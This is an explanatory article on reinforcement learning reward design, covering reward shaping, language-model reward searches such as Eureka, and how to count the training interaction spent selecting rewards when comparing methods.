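# Budget-matched comparisons of reward design in reinforcement learning

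## Reward functions, reward search and what a training run costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The score comes from a reward function, which a designer has to write. Designers usually write several, train the program on each, and keep whichever worked best. A budget-matched comparison of reward design gives every method the same total amount of training, including the training used to choose a reward.

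### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state, or part of it, and picks an action. The environment then passes into a new state, partly by chance, and the reward function R assigns a number to what happened. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and most algorithms discount it:

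G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, typically 0.99, so that early rewards count more than late ones. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Environment interaction is everything the agent does in the task, and researchers count it in steps or episodes. It takes hours and wears out parts on a physical robot, and it takes computing time in a simulator.

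Many experiments on reward design train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. The agent first acts for a fixed number of steps under its current policy, such as 512 in the grid-world experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state, and PPO compares what followed each action with that estimate. It then makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. To limit the size of the change, PPO gives no further credit for moving an action's probability in the same direction once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, from its value under the policy that gathered the data. After a few passes over the batch, PPO discards the data, so each round of updates requires new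 interaction with the environment.

### A task that pays only at the end

DoorKey-8×8 is a small puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds that researchers use as test tasks. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes its layout as two rooms separated by a wall with a locked door. The agent has to find and pick up a key in the first room, unlock the door and walk to a goal square in the second. The positions of the wall, door, key and agent change from episode to episode, and the agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells. The reward for reaching the goal after t steps is 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the time limit. As *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

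An untrained agent acts more or less at random and earns a reward only if it happens to complete the whole sequence, in order, within one episode. Until that happens, every episode returns zero, the critic learns to predict zero, and PPO has no basis for favoring one action over another, such as picking up the key over bumping into a wall. After 3,000 episodes with this reward alone, Wang and colleagues' agents reached the goal in 2.3% of their last hundred episodes, averaged over ten training seeds (a training seed is the random number that fixes the chance events of one run). On the 5×5 version, where random actions reach the goal far more often, the same procedure reached 99.8%.

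Reward shaping is the standard remedy. The designer adds bonuses for partial progress, such as 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, so an agent can learn from finding the key even if it gets no further. With hand-written and hand-tuned bonuses, the 8×8 agents reached the goal every time.

Shaping can also backfire. In the same study, a language model wrote a reward that gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting reward while its success rate stayed near 5%. An agent that laps a room moves forward on perhaps three actions in four, so at γ = 0.99 its bonuses add up to about 0.75 × 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.5. Reaching the goal gives less than 1 and ends the episode, which stops the bonuses, so circling is a better policy under that reward than solving the puzzle. Designers therefore need a task score, separate from the reward,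 that measures what they actually care about, such as the success rate.

### Which bonuses are safe

The problem is an old one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, already discussed an agent that learns to ride a bicycle and gets distracted by its bonus, and they worked out which bonuses avoid the trap. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, for instance minus the distance to the goal. This is the potential. On every move from a state s to a state s′, add to the task's own reward

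F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 0.25 when the door is open and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99. Opening the door adds 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475 to the reward. Closing it on the next step subtracts 0.25, which is 0.2475 after one step of discounting, so the two cancel. A plain bonus of 0.25 for each opening would let the agent collect reward by repeatedly opening and closing the door.

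The same cancellation works over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses sum to

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Set Φ to zero in the states that end an episode, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no say in where it starts, so the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. (An episode that runs into the time limit leaves a small remainder.) Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: beyond rescaling the reward by a positive factor, no other form of bonus is safe in general, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical guarantee requires a potential that does not change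 over time.

Most reward shaping used in practice lacks this guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that designers usually attach bonuses to subgoals by hand, and the rewards their language model generated are not potential-based either. Giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still lead the agent to choose a worse route.

The guarantee is also limited to the optimal policy and doesn't ensure that an agent will find that policy in the time available. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO on two MiniGrid tasks, where the agent must find the gap in a wall or in a line of lava. They first rewarded the agent for every move that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of 20 runs learned either task, and the agents moved in loops.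 When the same distances were used in potential-based form, agents on the wall task reached the goal in 97% of test episodes, about as often as agents with no shaping.

On the lava task, the potential-based version did some harm early on. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of training episodes ended in the lava, against 23% without shaping. This happened because Φ is set to zero wherever an episode ends and is negative everywhere else. A step into lava halfway along the route therefore earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The bonuses still sum to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, as the theorem requires, but a policy early in training responds to the immediate bonus. A different potential, based on the shortest walkable path, clearly sped up learning on this task. On the wall task, 3 of 10 runs with that potential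 never learned when the experimenters narrowed the agent's view, and they could not establish why.

A proof about the reward does not show how well an agent will learn from it, so designers find that out by training agents. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used 160 training runs of three million steps each to compare six reward conditions on two small grids.

### Reward design as a search problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the task of choosing a reward a general form. In the notation that later work uses, the reward design problem is to find

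R* = argmax E[F(A_M(R))], over all R in 𝓡.

𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration, and R is one of them. M is the environment, with its states, actions and transition probabilities. A_M is the learning algorithm run in that environment, which takes a reward function and returns a trained policy. F is the designer's task score, which assigns the policy a single number (this F is different from the shaping bonus above). E is the average over training seeds and any randomness in the environment. The solution R* is the reward function that produces the highest task score on average.

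R* need not resemble F. Singh and colleagues placed a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, their word for the task score, rose by one on each step when it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The best of the 3,240 reward functions they tried penalized thirst, giving −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness also penalized thirst.

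They found it by exhaustive search, with a lifetime of 75,000 steps for each trial. One lifetime for each of the 3,240 candidate rewards comes to 243 million steps, and they also averaged over several environments and tried several learning settings. They wanted to show what good rewards look like, so the amount of computation didn't matter for their purpose. But the formula doesn't count that computation. Evaluating A_M(R) for a single R takes one training run, or several if the average over seeds is to be informative. Equally good rewards get the same value whether the search found them on the first try or after 3,240 tries.

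The 2009 version counts part of the training, because its F scores the animal's whole life, including the time it spends learning. A reward that leads to slow learning therefore has lower fitness. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely cited language-model search for rewards, applies F to the trained policy alone, so slow learning matters only if it leaves the policy worse at the end. Neither version counts the lifetimes of the rejected candidates.

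### The design loop

Designers can't search all of 𝓡, so they approximate the argmax with a loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of automated methods, repeats a joking name for this loop, "graduate student descent". A person or a language model proposes one or more candidate rewards. The agent trains on each in a probe run, which is often shorter than full training. The designer scores the resulting policy, usually by the task score, and checks the training statistics for signs of what went wrong, then revises the reward and probes again. When the rounds run out or a candidate does well enough, the designer selects one reward and starts the final training run, whose result is usually the one in the published table. A reward search is one complete pass through this whole procedure.

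Wang and colleagues report one such search on DoorKey-8×8. The language model's first reward function gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key. A probe run of 500 episodes reached 29% success. The model replaced the holding bonus with one for getting further across the grid, and the second probe reached 67%. It then increased the milestone bonuses and added more exploration bonuses, and the third probe reached 78%. The model revised the reward once more, removing the exploration bonuses, and this version was used without a probe in a final training run of 3,000 episodes, which reached 99%. The final run started from an untrained policy, so what the agents had learned in the probe runs carried over only through the text of the reward.

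Proposing a reward and checking its code for errors use no environment interaction, but these checks don't show how well an agent will learn from the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View* shows one round of Eureka on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all eight passed verification, and an agent trained on each for a million steps. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to none. The round used eight million steps, seven million of them on rewards that the search then dropped.

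People who write rewards by hand go through the same loop, usually without keeping a log. In a survey by Booth and colleagues that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were suboptimal.

The comparisons below also involve two other tasks. One is KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid puzzle, in which the agent has to pick up a ball behind a locked door. The key is in a different room, and according to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the instructions don't tell the agent where. As in DoorKey, the only reward comes at the end.

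Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that receives reward at every step for moving forward and staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. The task's built-in reward is therefore dense, and there is no defined point of success. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and researchers usually report the episode's return as the task score.

On all three tasks, a researcher can run the loop, take the winning reward and publish only the curve of the final training run. The probe runs used the same environment and the same kind of interaction as that final run. How much of the loop's interaction should a comparison count toward the winning reward's budget?

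## Counting the interaction spent on designing a reward

If a comparison is meant to measure how much interaction each method requires to produce a trained policy, it should count all the interaction used to design the reward. A designer who skipped the reward search could have used that interaction for something else, such as a longer run with the task's original reward.

### From one probe to a whole search

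The simplest search tries K candidate rewards one after another, in probe runs of N_p episodes each, and then trains on the chosen reward for N_f episodes:

total budget = K·N_p + N_f

For Wang and colleagues' searches on the MiniGrid tasks, the total is 3 × 500 + 3,000 = 4,500 episodes. A curve of the final run alone omits the 1,500 design episodes, a third of the total. On Hopper, each probe lasts 200 episodes and the final run lasts 1,000, so the total is 3 × 200 + 1,000 = 1,600.

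Both totals are upper bounds. On tasks with a success rate, the search stops probing as soon as one probe reaches 95% success. If the first probe does so, the MiniGrid total is 3,500 episodes. A control that gets the full 4,500 episodes therefore gets at least as many as the search used. Early stopping was rare. When the experimenters compared three language models as reward writers, only two of the 20 searches with Claude Opus 5 stopped early.

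Most searches try several candidates per round, and some repeat the whole procedure from the beginning and keep the best result. In that case

K = restarts × rounds × candidates per round.

If the designer trains each candidate with several seeds to get a steadier estimate, K is also multiplied by the number of seeds. Extra seeds for the final run differ because they measure how reliable the result is. Every method in a comparison needs them, but someone who wants a single working policy would not run them.

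The amount of interaction a failed candidate reward uses depends on when it fails. The preliminary check in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* runs each candidate for a single environment step. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 29 rejected drafts, each of which required a model call but no training. A reward that crashes the program halfway through training has used half a training run, and those steps belong in the count.

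The steps used to train the probe policies that Wang and colleagues discard also count. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a less wasteful option, in which each candidate's training starts from the best policy of the previous round. This reuses the earlier interaction, but that interaction still counts toward the total. After five rounds of 50 million steps each, such a policy can have trained for 250 million steps, although its last run lasted only 50 million.

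Testing a policy also takes interaction. Wang and colleagues avoid any extra interaction by scoring their final policies on the last hundred training episodes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* pauses each training run at up to 20 points to test the current policy. On its robot-arm tasks, where an episode lasts 500 steps, ten test episodes per pause would take 20 × 10 × 500 = 100,000 steps, or 10% of the length of a million-step training run. Evaluation can even take more interaction than learning. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) analyze an algorithm that runs each policy once to learn and eight more times to estimate values from fresh data, and they count all nine episodes.

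Finally, developing the search method also takes interaction. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* developed its own method by trying 24 configurations on four tasks, with three to seven searches for most combinations. Based on the published number of steps per search, this took about 7 billion steps, equivalent to 180 searches with the finished method. Counting all of these steps against one task would be unreasonable, because the method can now be used for any task. But leaving them out makes the method look better than it should on the four tasks used to tune it. The steps could instead be divided among the tasks that benefit, or results could be reported on tasks that weren't used for tuning, as the paper also does.

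With V for the interaction spent on evaluation, T for the interaction spent on tuning the method, and n for the number of tasks that share the tuning, the full count is

total budget = K·N_p + V + T/n + N_f.

Hand-crafted rewards fall under the same formula, although K is usually unknown for them.

### Episodes and steps are different currencies

The formula works in episodes or in steps, but the two can give very different answers. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give the example of two agents in a maze. One explores thoroughly and takes 9,999 steps to finish its first episode, while the other reaches the goal by chance after 100. By the second episode, the first agent may already be close to optimal. On a plot against episodes it seems to have learned much faster, but it has also had a hundred times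 as much experience. They recommend a fixed budget of steps when the speed of learning matters.

Episodes on DoorKey-8×8 are longest when the agent fails. MiniGrid's default time limit for this task is ten steps per grid cell, or 10 × 8 × 8 = 640 steps. An agent that never finds the goal uses all 640 in every episode, while one that has solved the puzzle needs perhaps 30. At 640 steps each, 4,500 episodes take 2.88 million steps.

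Now take a search with the same 4,500 episodes. Suppose that every probe episode runs to the limit, and that the agent in the final run fails for 500 episodes and then succeeds in 30 steps each time:

- probes: 1,500 × 640 = 960,000 steps
- final run: 500 × 640 + 2,500 × 30 = 395,000 steps

The total is about 1.36 million steps, less than half of what the failing agent used. On this task, an episode-matched comparison gives the failing agent more than twice as much experience and, with PPO, more than twice as many updates. If a shaped reward wins such a comparison, it does so with fewer steps.

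In Hopper, a fall ends the episode, so matching by number of episodes gives the better agent more experience, which it can use to improve further.

Counting episodes also favors one long run over several short ones. Every probe starts from an untrained policy, so its episodes are short. A control that uses the same number of episodes to extend a single run adds them at the end, when the robot stays up longer. Suppose that episodes average 50 steps during the first 200 episodes and 250 steps after the first thousand. Three probes of 200 episodes then use 30,000 steps, while 600 episodes at the end of a long run use 150,000. Wang and colleagues update the policy after every 2,048 steps on this task, so each probe would contain four full updates and the extension would contain 73.

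Wang and colleagues match their controls by number of episodes on both tasks. The control that trains on the original reward with the extended budget probably received more steps than the search on both tasks, though for different reasons. This makes a win for the learned reward more convincing on DoorKey and a win for the control harder to interpret on Hopper.

Steps are the safer unit for these tasks. They also keep computing time predictable, because a poor agent can take a very long time to finish a fixed number of episodes, as Patterson and colleagues point out. Episodes make sense when each attempt requires a lot of setup however long it lasts, for instance when a person has to put a robot and its objects back in place before each one.

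### What a Eureka search costs

Eureka, the search by Ma and colleagues, starts from a description of the task in words and the source code of the environment, with any existing reward removed. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
2. An agent trains with PPO on each reward whose code runs. Training takes place in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor.
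3. The program computes the task score of each trained policy and picks the best reward of the round.
4. It compiles a text summary of the winner's training run, with the task score and the value of each component of the reward at several points in training. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
5. The language model receives the winning reward and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions for the next round.

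After five rounds, the search returns the best reward from any round. That makes 16 × 5 = 80 policy trainings.

The batch is large partly to make it likely that at least one reward runs. If only 30% of the rewards ran, the chance that all 16 in a batch failed would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. Ma and colleagues found at least one working reward in the first batch on every task. Since rewards that don't run can't be used for training, 80 is again an upper bound.

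The full search, which takes 80 trainings, was run five times per task, for a total of 400. The paper describes these runs as random restarts, a standard way to find a better optimum. A comparison should count 80 trainings per result if the five results are averaged, but 400 if only the best is kept, because selecting it required all five searches.

### Design budgets in recent work

Searches vary widely in how much training they use relative to the final run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, describe a search that builds rewards from reusable components. It trains on three candidates in each of nine rounds, and the whole procedure is run three times, with only the best result kept. This takes 81 training runs of 3,000 epochs each, compared with 20,000 epochs for the final run, where an epoch is one cycle of data collection and updating. Lee and colleagues run five rounds in which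 they use a model that can interpret images to assess, from recordings, how well the trained policies follow the instructions.

The multiple in the table is the design budget divided by the length of one final run. *A Bird's-Eye View* and Lee and colleagues give no separate length for a final run, so their budgets are divided by the length of one training run in the search. The multiple excludes evaluation and the tuning of the method.

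| Search | Trainings | Design budget | Final run | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, DoorKey-8×8 | up to 3 | 1,500 episodes (at most 0.96 million steps) | 3,000 episodes | 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, Hopper | up to 3 | 600 episodes (at most 0.6 million steps) | 1,000 episodes | 0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, MLREF | 81 | 243,000 epochs | 20,000 epochs | 12 |
| Liu and colleagues, their runs of Eureka | 80 | 240,000 epochs | 20,000 epochs | 12 |
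| Lee and colleagues, tabletop robot arm | 20 | 1 billion steps | 50 million steps | 20 |
| Lee and colleagues, humanoid robot | 40 | 400 million steps | 10 million steps | 40 |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most tasks | 40 | 40 million steps | 1 million steps | 40 |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, assistive robot | 40 | 800 million steps | 20 million steps | 40 |

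The number of training runs is a poor guide to how many times the final run's interaction is spent on designing the reward. Liu and colleagues train on twice as many candidate rewards as *A Bird's-Eye View*, but their probes last less than a sixth as long as the final run, so this multiple is less than a third as large. Short probes save interaction only if the candidate that scores best in them would also score best in full-length runs.

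Some published searches are larger than the ones in the table. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, three language-model methods from 2025 used 112 candidates (REvolve), 88 (RF-Agent) and 80 (R*) in their original settings, and the benchmark cut all three to 40. CARD, also from 2025, writes one reward per round and used three rounds. It trains on a new reward only if that reward scores recorded successes above recorded failures, a check that needs no new interaction.

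In all but the smallest of these searches, designing the reward takes most of the interaction steps. When design takes 40 times as many steps as the final run, the final run accounts for one step in 41.

The cost does not have to grow in proportion to the number of candidates. The reward has no influence on how the environment responds to an action, so a record of what the agent did can be scored again under any other reward. Chen and Zhang work out how much this can save in theory. They consider an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and a list of M reward functions that the learner knows in advance. The aim is a policy for each reward whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. Learning each one separately multiplies the cost of a single reward by M. Their algorithm needs on the order of

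(S·A·H³ / ε²) · log M

episodes, leaving aside further logarithmic factors. For 80 rewards the natural logarithm is about 4.4.

Eureka could not save interaction this way as it stands, because it generates later candidates only after trying the earlier ones, and PPO discards its data after each update. Methods that store old experience can share some of it between candidates. In LaRes, another 2025 method that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, each reward has its own agent, and all the agents learn from a common store of experience that the program rescores under every reward. For such a method, the accurate count is the number of steps taken in the environment, which K·N_p would overstate.

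### Rewards learned in other ways

Many learned rewards don't come from separate probe runs, and for these the interaction sits elsewhere.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, train the reward and the policy together. A neural network with parameters η produces a bonus, called an intrinsic reward, which is added to the task's own reward. The policy, with parameters θ, takes a learning step on the sum of the two. The algorithm then works out how a small change in η would have altered that step, and adjusts η in the direction that raises the return from the task's own reward alone:

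θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_task+bonus(θ)

η′ = η + β ∇_θ′ J_task(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

J is the expected return, and α and β are the step sizes. The second update can reuse the data from the first, with a correction for the change in policy, so the reward needs no extra interaction and the design budget is close to zero. A learning curve plotted against environment steps from the start of policy training already includes all the interaction, except for any runs used to choose β and similar settings.

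*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng et al., 2020) separates training a reward from evaluating it. The method trains the reward over many lifetimes, each of which begins with a fresh agent and ends after a set number of episodes. It then freezes the reward and gives it to new agents. The evaluation curves cover only a new agent's lifetime, so they leave out the interaction used in all the earlier lifetimes. That interaction is the design budget. Because the reward is meant to serve many agents, the budget can be divided among those that use it, but for a single agent on a single task, all of it counts.

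Reward models fitted to preferences fall between these cases. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. If r̂ is the reward model and σ₁ and σ₂ are the clips, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

P(σ₁ preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over σ₁) / [exp(Σ r̂ over σ₁) + exp(Σ r̂ over σ₂)],

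and training adjusts r̂ to fit the recorded choices. Collecting clips, fitting the model and training the policy go on at the same time. Nearly all the clips come from the policy's own training, so an axis in time steps includes the interaction that produced them. What it omits is the time of the people who make the comparisons.

PEBBLE, a later preference method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), adds an exploration phase before anyone gives feedback. The agent receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show varied behavior. This phase is easy to forget because it involves no task reward, but it still uses environment steps. The PEBBLE experiments used 10,000 steps for it and included them in the learning curves.

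If someone trains a new policy from scratch on a finished reward model, all the interaction that went into the first policy becomes design budget for the second, because the reward would not exist without that interaction. The same applies when someone freezes and reuses a jointly learned bonus.

### Steps, hours, money and people

Environment steps are one cost among several, and which one is scarce depends on the setting.

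On a physical robot, the limiting resource is usually the number of steps. At 20 actions per second, a million steps take 14 hours and a search of 40 million takes 23 days of uninterrupted movement, not counting repairs or resets. In simulation, the robot-arm searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most of which also use 40 million steps, averaged about five hours each on eight virtual processors.

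Even in simulation, the computation needed per step varies between tasks. The same benchmark reports about 1,600 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) for 214 searches on its assistive-robot tasks, at 800 million steps per search, and about 2,200 GPU-hours for 93 searches on its humanoid tasks, at 40 million steps per search. A million steps therefore took about 34 seconds of GPU time on the assistive robot and 35 minutes on the humanoid, roughly 60 times as long. The two groups use different learning algorithms and different simulators, both of which affect GPU time. Step counts allow a fair comparison of methods on one task with one learning algorithm, but they are a poor measure of how much computation different tasks need.

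Elapsed time depends on how many trainings can run in parallel. The 16 candidates in a Eureka round are independent, so with 16 machines the round takes as long as one training run. With 80 machines, the five restarts can also run in parallel, and all 400 trainings finish in the time of five. Wang and colleagues' search has only three probes, but they have to run in sequence because each reward is based on the result of the previous one, so the search still takes three probe lengths.

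Parallel copies of the environment have a similar effect within a run. Lee and colleagues train the robot arm for 50 million steps in 2,048 copies, so each copy runs about 24,000 steps in sequence. The humanoid trains for only 10 million steps, but in 16 copies, so each copy runs 625,000.

Language-model calls are often cheap by comparison. Wang and colleagues estimate that 466 calls in their comparison of language models cost $9.49, about two cents each. The roughly 1,500 searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* took about 200,000 calls and 2.2 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), or about 130 calls and 1.5 million tokens per search. Model calls account for more of the cost when a model has to judge images of every trained policy, and Lee and colleagues list the high cost of running such a model among the limits of their method.

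Human time is the scarce resource in preference learning. Christiano and colleagues reported between 30 minutes and five hours of human labor per experiment, while their agents trained for millions of steps. Most automated reward design is also meant to save human time. If a search replaces a week of an engineer's work with a night of simulation, its users may find it worthwhile at almost any number of steps.

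The best case for ignoring simulated steps is a project that needs only one policy and has a fast simulator. Ma and colleagues aimed to find good rewards by using a lot of computation, and they evaluate Eureka's candidates in Isaac Gym because it can speed up policy learning by up to a factor of a thousand. Someone who uses such a simulator to train a robot hand to spin a pen cares whether the policy works and how long the project takes, so the number of simulated steps has little practical importance.

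The argument is sound for deciding whether to use the method, but weaker as a defense of a comparison between methods. If 80 extra training runs take almost no resources, the hand-crafted reward could have had them too, for tuning its coefficients or for a longer run. A researcher who doesn't match environment steps still has to match some other measure, such as GPU-hours, elapsed time on the same machines or hours of human work. Patterson and colleagues advise experimenters to measure whatever best reflects the goal of the experiment. For a claim that an agent learns faster with a new reward, that means environment steps, including those used to find the reward.

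## Why learning curves drawn after selection mislead

A post-selection curve is a learning curve whose horizontal axis starts at zero when the final training run begins. It leaves out the environment interaction used to search for a reward, so the method looks faster than it was. If the researcher plots the same run that won the selection, the reward also looks better than it is, because some of that run's score came from the luck that helped it win. Training again with new seeds removes this bias, but the curve still leaves out the interaction used in the search.

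### The shifted origin

Suppose an agent first reaches 80% success after t episodes of the final training run. If the search used K probes of N_p episodes each, the method needed K·N_p + t episodes in total. When every method has the same design budget, leaving out K·N_p doesn't change the order of the curves, because including it would shift them all to the right by the same distance. When the budgets differ, leaving it out can put the curves in the wrong order.

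Let D_L be the design budget of a learned reward and t_L the number of final-run episodes until the agent reaches the threshold. D_H and t_H are the same quantities for a hand-crafted reward. On a post-selection plot, the learned reward is ahead if t_L < t_H. With the design budgets included, it is ahead only if

D_L + t_L < D_H + t_H,

which is the same as

t_H − t_L > D_L − D_H.

The lead in the final run has to be larger than the difference in design budgets. If it is smaller, the order reverses.

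People tune their rewards too, but take D_H as zero for now. If agents learn s times as fast with the learned reward, then t_L = t_H/s, and the condition becomes

t_H > D_L · s/(s − 1).

With a design budget of 1,500 episodes, a learned reward that doubles the speed of learning reduces the total number of episodes only if the agent would need more than 3,000 with the hand-crafted reward. A fivefold speed-up lowers that threshold to 1,875. No speed-up can lower it below 1,500, because an agent that needs fewer episodes than that with the hand-crafted reward finishes training before the learned reward exists.

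The learned reward's lead within the final run also can't be longer than that run, and most of the searches compared above used 12 to 40 times as much interaction as one final run. When only one policy is needed and that interaction is counted, even a reward that solved the task instantly would be behind any alternative that used no search and reached the threshold within its own run. The learned reward can come out ahead only if the alternative doesn't reach the threshold in that run, and then it matters whether the alternative would have reached it with more training.

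The search episodes also need to be counted when comparing the heights of the curves. After a search of 1,500 episodes, the point at 3,000 on a post-selection curve represents 4,500 episodes of interaction, and the comparison curve would reach 4,500 only beyond the right edge of the plot. The gap at that edge overstates the difference if the comparison curve is still rising, though the missing part may not matter much if the curve has levelled off. An agent with a flat curve may still be improving, especially on a task that gives reward only at the end. Only a longer run can show whether it is, so some experimenters give the comparison condition the extra episodes.

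Learning curves can be even more misleading when a search starts each candidate from the best earlier policy. If the final run also starts that way, its curve begins well above zero because the agent learned much of the task in earlier rounds, which the horizontal axis omits.

### The refined reward on DoorKey

Wang and colleagues include a chart of this kind, and they state in both the text and the caption that it excludes probe episodes. It shows the number of final-run episodes agents need to reach 80% success. On DoorKey-5×5 and DoorKey-8×8, agents trained on the refined reward (the one the search produced) need fewer of these episodes than agents trained on the hand-crafted reward.

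The chart shows the leads as bars without numbers, but the minimum lead needed can be calculated. A full search uses 1,500 episodes. Counting those episodes, the refined reward is ahead on DoorKey-8×8 only if its agents reach 80% success more than 1,500 episodes before the hand-crafted agents do. The hand-crafted agents would then have to reach 80% in the second half of their 3,000-episode run, and the refined reward would have to be more than twice as fast. By the end of training, the hand-crafted agents succeeded every time and the refined ones 97.6% of the time on average, so the case for the refined reward on this task depends on speed.

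The omission matters even more on DoorKey-5×5, where agents already succeed almost every time with the task's own reward, which needs no search. Wang and colleagues describe the task as mainly a test of sample efficiency, or how little interaction an agent needs. The search often solved this task within one or two rounds, so the correction may be 500 or 1,000 episodes instead of 1,500, but a comparison of sample efficiency still has to include it.

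The chart doesn't show which reward took less interaction overall, because the hand-crafted bonuses were also tuned, and the number of episodes this took wasn't recorded. If a person had spent 1,500 episodes on that tuning, the published ranking would still hold.

In the DoorKey-8×8 search described earlier, the post-selection curve starts at zero episodes with an untrained agent and ends at 3,000 with 99% success. Including the 1,500 episodes used for selection shifts the curve to run from 1,500 to 4,500, so the result plotted at 1,000 episodes actually took 2,500.

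Before the final run began, the search had already produced a policy with 78% success, just short of the threshold. If the threshold had been 75%, the search would have reached it before the post-selection curve began, but the chart would still have counted from zero.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

A probe score depends on the reward and on chance: the network's starting weights, the positions of keys and doors, and the random actions that happen to lead the agent to the goal. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate therefore selects for lucky runs as well as good rewards.

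A simple model shows how much each contributes. Let the score of candidate i be

Xᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ,

where qᵢ is the reward's quality, meaning the average score it would get over many training seeds, and eᵢ is the noise in this one run. Suppose that quality varies between candidates around a mean μ with standard deviation σ_q, that the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ_e, and that both follow normal distributions and are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ_q² + σ_e²), and the best of N has an expected value of

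μ + m_N · √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

Here m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for N = 3, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.43 for N = 80.

To find the winner's expected quality, start from a single candidate. The best estimate of its quality, given its score, is

μ + [σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)] · (Xᵢ − μ).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between rewards. Selection uses only the scores, so the formula also holds for the winner. On average, the remaining share of the winner's lead over the mean, σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²), is luck. That share doesn't depend on the number of candidates, N, but the lead grows with N, so the amount of luck in it does too.

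Take an average quality of 50% success, with quality and noise each having a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Half of the winner's lead is then luck:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 56% | 6 points |
| 16 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80 | 84% | 67% | 17 points |

With 80 candidates, the search finds a reward that is actually 17 points better than average, but its winning score is 34 points above average. If all 80 rewards were equally good, noise alone would still put the top score 24 points above average.

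The model is simplified in two ways. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the normal distribution fits poorly when many candidates come close to solving the task. And in a search such as Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, the 80 rewards are not independent draws. Each round revises the previous round's winner, so a candidate that wins by luck also affects the next batch.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the value the most, even if the estimates are right on average. The same problem arises when machine-learning researchers choose a model's settings by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held back. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance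 Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that low variance in the score used for selection is at least as important as lack of bias. A noisy score can be right on average for every candidate and still be too high for the one that wins. The risk is greater when researchers try more settings or have less data behind each score, and in reward design it grows with the number of candidates and the noise in each probe.

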